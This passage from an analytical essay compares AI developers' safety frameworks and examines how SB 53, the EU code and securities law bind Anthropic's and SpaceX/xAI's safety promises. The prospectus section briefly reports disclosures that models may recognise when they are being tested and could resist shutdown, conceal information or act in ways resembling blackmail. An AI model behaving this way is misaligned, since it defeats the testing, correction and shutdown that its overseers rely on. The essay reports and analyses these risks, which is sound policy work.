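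An earlier deletion seems to have gone largely unnoticed for months. In 2023 Anthropic promised to define the safeguards level it calls ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported in May 2025 that the company had reached ASL-3 without keeping this promise. A spokesperson called the 2023 policy outdated and pointed to the October 2024 revision. The main version history did not mention the promise's removal, but a redline linked from the same page showed it. Anthropic also replied that its current policy did define capability thresholds for ASL-4, but the original promise had also covered tests that would give early warning of those capabilities.

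OpenAI had a similar episode. In April 2025 Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, pointed out that OpenAI's new framework no longer required safety tests of some fine-tuned models and that the framework's list of changes omitted this. In both cases the texts were public, and an outsider found the deletion by comparing the old and new versions, which most investors in *Lazy Prices* evidently failed to do.

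In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had completed a round of evaluations three days late and that some tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. The EU code now requires signatories to record such lapses. Anthropic then doubled the interval between evaluations, arguing that rushing made them worse. That may be true, but the change also shows how a company that can amend its own rules may respond to a breach by relaxing the rule.

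### A voluntary policy beside a legal one

Anthropic describes the RSP as "the voluntary framework we use to mitigate catastrophic risks". It uses a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, to meet its legal duties. It introduced that document in December 2025, shortly before SB 53 took effect. Anthropic's Transparency Hub (2026) lists the two documents together.

SB 53's duty to justify a material modification applies only to the frontier AI framework. If that framework is the compliance document, and the pause commitment was only in the RSP, then SB 53 did not require Anthropic to explain why it removed the commitment, and Anthropic voluntarily explained one of the most important changes to a safety policy in 2026.

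California's Attorney General could still treat the RSP as a frontier AI framework, whatever the company calls it. SB 53 defines such a framework by its contents, and the RSP arguably fits that definition. The act has no express rule for a developer that publishes two such documents.

A developer with both a legally required document and a voluntary one has a reason to put its minimum obligations in the first and its ambitions in the second. Companies may have responded similarly to the waiver rule, by writing codes of ethics too weak to need waivers. Having two documents could also benefit the public, because a developer might publish ambitious goals that it would leave out of a document the state can enforce. Finding out which effect is larger would require comparing the two texts commitment by commitment. Rule 10b-5 and SB 53's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk apply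 to both documents.

The legal document can also be hard to enforce if its wording is unclear. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing a coding model without the misalignment safeguards that OpenAI's framework required for models highly skilled at cyberattacks. OpenAI replied that the requirement applied only if a model could also work autonomously over long periods, and called the wording of its own framework ambiguous.

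### How other developers worded their promises

OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI published frameworks in 2025, before any American law required them. The table includes one passage from each: OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April), Google DeepMind's updated Frontier Safety Framework (February), Meta's Frontier AI Framework (February), and xAI's Risk Management Framework (August).

| Developer | What it undertook in 2025 | How it limited the undertaking |
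|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Halt development of a model with "critical" capabilities until it has specified adequate safeguards | It may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards |
| Google | Apply recommended safeguards at set levels of capability | Its adoption of them may depend on whether others adopt similar ones |
| Meta | Stop development if a model could uniquely enable a listed catastrophe and Meta cannot reduce the risk | The word "uniquely" excludes a model that adds to a danger that other tools already make possible |
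| xAI | Keep harmful answers below one in 20 on restricted queries, and dishonest answers below one in two on a test called MASK | Nearly half the answers on the second test could be dishonest |

xAI's passage is the most specific by the measures in the text studies because it contains numbers. But its honesty threshold is a good example of the precise but easy-to-meet promise that theory predicts. Meta used the firmest verb, "stop", but applied it only in narrow circumstances. OpenAI and Google both used "may" to make their commitments depend on competitors, although OpenAI also promised to announce any such adjustment publicly.

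Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy moved closer to what two of its main rivals had already written. After 2005, by contrast, companies' risk factors converged because the weaker ones improved. Anthropic's move in the opposite direction is only one case, but it suggests that the developers who promised most before a mandate may not keep doing so.

SaferAI, a French nonprofit, has scored the frameworks more systematically. In 2025 its researchers assessed twelve companies' documents against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyzes and treats risks, and how it governs that process. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%. Anthropic scored highest, followed by OpenAI with 33%. Meta received 22%, Google DeepMind 20% and xAI 18%. A company that adopted all the best practices found across the twelve documents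 would have scored 52%. Nearly all the companies failed to set numerical limits on acceptable risk or to specify the capabilities at which they would pause development.

These scores measure documents, not conduct, and depend on how SaferAI weighted its criteria. They predate version 3.0 of the RSP, so Anthropic's score reflects a version that still included the pause commitment. The scores are mainly useful here as a baseline. If SaferAI applied the same criteria to the frameworks in force in 2027, the change in scores would show whether the documents had improved under SB 53, though twelve companies would provide little statistical evidence.

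### What the prospectuses contain

Risk factors took up 93 of the 335 pages (about 28%) in Anthropic's prospectus, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. In a September draft, Wang and Soni (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing*, had counted about 80 of 261 pages on risk factors and 48 on the business itself. SpaceX's prospectus used about 38 of 277 pages (about 14%) for risk factors, which also covered rockets and satellites. The text studies show that length alone is a poor measure of how informative a disclosure is.

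Some of Anthropic's passages are informative. In the September draft, Anthropic wrote that its models may be aware of being tested, and called this "a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety". This statement concerns its present methods and helps readers decide how much weight to give any test result in a framework. Anthropic also described models that could "resist shutdown", conceal information or behave in ways "resembling blackmail".

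Anthropic presents the RSP and the Frontier Safety Roadmap in its prospectus as measures against these dangers, according to a summary by the Chinese business site Huxiu (2026). Huxiu counted nine safety-related risk factors, six of which concern AI itself, including weapons development, cyberattacks and AI systems that improve themselves.

SpaceX's AI risk factors are mostly about products and regulators. PC Gamer's *SpaceX has listed Grok's 'spicy' mode as a risk* quotes a warning that some modes of xAI's chatbot, Grok, are designed to be less reserved than its standard offerings. SpaceX also disclosed that government agencies were investigating harmful content, among other matters, and The Jerusalem Post reported its warning that it could lose access to some markets because of inquiries into sexually abusive imagery. MLex's *SpaceX unit xAI faces intense regulatory scrutiny, says initial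 US S-1 filing* (2026) says the company listed the EU AI Act, SB 53 and the RAISE Act among its regulatory risks. The filing therefore presents a law meant to protect the public from catastrophe to investors as a possible cost to the company.

A shareholder group's complaint about the SpaceX prospectus also concerned money. SOC Investment Group objected in a letter that SpaceX had left out Elon Musk's statement in March that xAI was "being rebuilt from the foundations up", according to Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions*. It asked whether SpaceX had considered that staff departures might have reduced the value of xAI's assets. Departures can also affect a developer's safety work, but the passages Bloomberg Government reports are about accounting.

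Anthropic's financial disclosures also help outsiders judge its safety promises, because they indicate what a pause would cost. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports revenue of $16.96 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and about $895 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing. More than 80% of the quarter's revenue came from models less than six months old, and at least $417 billion of the computing commitments must be paid however the business performs, according to Hürriyet Daily News. Stopping model releases would be very expensive for a company in that position. By comparison, SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million equals about eight minutes of Anthropic's revenue in that quarter.

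Wang and Soni found that Anthropic did not disclose in the September draft how much it spent on safety research, although it had recently reported that safety work took up roughly 6% of its research computing during one sampled week in July. If Anthropic published that figure every year, investors and the public could track it.

### A threshold that investors heard about first

On 2 November Anthropic amended its prospectus and added a warning about the RSP. According to Rijo, the company wrote that its internal estimates and expectations for future models indicate that it "may imminently meet" the policy's definition of dramatically accelerated progress due to AI. Version 3.1 of the policy had clarified this threshold in April.

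UA.News' *Anthropic may near AI self-improvement threshold*, which summarizes a TechCrunch report, gives more of the passage. Anthropic had not found that any current model exceeded the threshold, and was still assessing the data. It admitted that it had not always immediately recognized when development sped up. It also disclosed that it was considering updating the RSP to preserve human control over frontier model development.

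Anthropic's admission to investors that a problem had already occurred matters because the company in *Harman* had warned that a problem might occur when it allegedly already had. Anthropic's securities filing also disclosed a possible change to its safety policy while the change was still under consideration, which was earlier than SB 53 would have required. SB 53 would have required notice only after a material modification, and only if the RSP counts as the statutory framework.

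Anthropic's reason for adding the passage is less clear. Its estimates may have changed in the intervening week, its lawyers may have worried about liability, or SEC staff may have asked for more disclosure. National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1* compares successive versions of the prospectus for signs of SEC comments, but it concentrates on financial items and acknowledges that companies also make changes for other reasons. The SEC publishes its comment letters no sooner than 20 business days after a registration statement takes effect, so its correspondence with Anthropic could not appear before about mid-December 2026.

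### Whether the warnings bind anyone

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, was unimpressed by the prospectus. In his reading, Anthropic mentions existential risk only briefly, plays down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, and will not slow development unless the rest of the industry does too. He describes such filings as mostly repetitive boilerplate. Jay Ritter, an expert on share offerings quoted in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, said companies going public commonly list a wide range of risks.

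The passages about catastrophe are also framed in terms of risk to investors. Boston 25 News quotes Anthropic's warning that its models could develop too fast for adequate safety measures, which could lead to accidents and regulation and "could adversely affect our business". Harm to other people is presented as a cause of harm to shareholders. The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* highlights a similar warning, that the company may discover some capabilities only after releasing a model and might then have to withdraw or retrain it "at significant expense".

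Anthropic's risk factor warning that a model might resist shutdown is also not a promise to prevent it, and the warning may protect the company if investors later sue. The critics are right that 93 pages of warnings create no duty to make the models safer.

The prospectus still exposes the company to a kind of liability that a web page does not. Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 lets people who bought shares under a registration statement sue if it contained a material misstatement or left out a necessary material fact. They don't have to prove that the company was reckless or intended to deceive them, and they usually don't have to show that they relied on the statement. The safe harbor for forward-looking statements also excludes initial public offerings.

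Suppose a developer sells 200 million shares at $200 each and states in its prospectus that it tests whether every model can help with biological weapons before using it internally. But it had carelessly skipped the test for two models. When this becomes public, the share price falls to $170. Buyers who still hold those shares could claim up to $30 each, or $6 billion in total. Each buyer would have to trace their shares to that offering, and the company could reduce the damages by proving that something else caused part of the fall.

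Section 11 also makes directors and underwriters liable for misstatements unless they investigated with reasonable care. Anthropic's prospectus lists 22 underwriters, so several banks had a financial reason to check whether it described the company's safety practices accurately. SB 53 gives no outside firm a comparable reason to check a developer's framework.

Section 11 concerns the accuracy of the registration statement when it takes effect. SpaceX said its prospectus was "accurate only as of its date". If a company accurately described its safety policy in a registration statement that took effect in November 2026, then weakened the policy in March 2027, Section 11 would not help investors unless the company's leaders had already decided on the change in November and left it out of the statement.

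### A weaker framework in March 2027

The hypothetical developer that deletes its promise to pause on Monday 1 March 2027 might also have listed on a stock market in November 2026, with a financial year ending in December. A newly listed company has 90 days after its financial year ends to file its first annual report, so several deadlines would fall close together.

| Deadline | Document | Main reader |
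|---|---|---|
| Monday 8 March | Updated framework and changelog under the EU code | The AI Office |
| Wednesday 31 March | New framework and justification, if the change is material, under SB 53 and the RAISE Act | The public |
| Wednesday 31 March | First Form 10-K, with risk factors | Investors |
| Monday 17 May | First Form 10-Q of the year, with material changes to the risk factors | Investors |

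No item on Form 8-K requires the company to report the deletion, and the new risk factors have to mention it only if it is material to investors. But if the company published a risk factor in November warning that "our commitment to pause could delay our products", it can't repeat that sentence in the 10-K. A warning that it "may revise" its safety policies would also be misleading unless the company disclosed that it had just revised one.

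The public justification and the 10-K are due on the same day, and the company has a reason to emphasize different things in each. It might tell the public that its old threshold no longer reflected the real danger, and tell investors that a pause would have put it behind competitors. Both reasons could be true, but someone who read only one document would miss either the financial motive or the company's doubts about its tests. Journalists, regulators and plaintiffs' lawyers can compare the two, as the judge did with Cruise's public statements and its reports to regulators.

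The company's lawyers will anticipate this and make the two texts agree, either by giving both reasons in both places or by cutting both texts until neither contains anything the other could contradict. Anthropic's record is one example of the first, better outcome. It publicly gave competition as a reason for dropping its pause commitment in February 2026, and it told investors that its safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors". But Anthropic published those reasons before it had public shareholders who could sue.

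Shareholders have little power to reverse such a decision at either newly listed company. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states that a company owned by the founders holds 50.1% of the votes on matters put to shareholders generally, while the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the board. According to Mowshowitz, the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states that Musk will control the outcome of matters that require shareholder approval. Investors therefore cannot easily force either company to restore a safeguard or to remove one that costs too much. They can still sell their shares, the kind of pressure that Christensen and colleagues looked for in the mining industry.

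As a public benefit corporation under Delaware law, Anthropic has two duties that an ordinary corporation does not. It must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects and against its stated purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI "for the long-term benefit of humanity". Shareholders in a listed company can sue to enforce these duties if they together hold at least $2 million of its shares. Such a suit would be hard to win, because Delaware law protects directors who make an informed and disinterested decision that a person of sound judgment could approve. People who own no shares cannot sue under this provision.

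Delaware law also requires Anthropic to report to its shareholders at least every two years on how it has promoted its public benefit. The report must include the objectives the board has set, its standards for measuring progress, and factual information about whether the company met the objectives. SB 53 does not require such a report. If the board made the dated goals in Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap its objectives, the company would have to tell shareholders which ones it had missed. But the board could instead choose objectives that the company is unlikely to miss.
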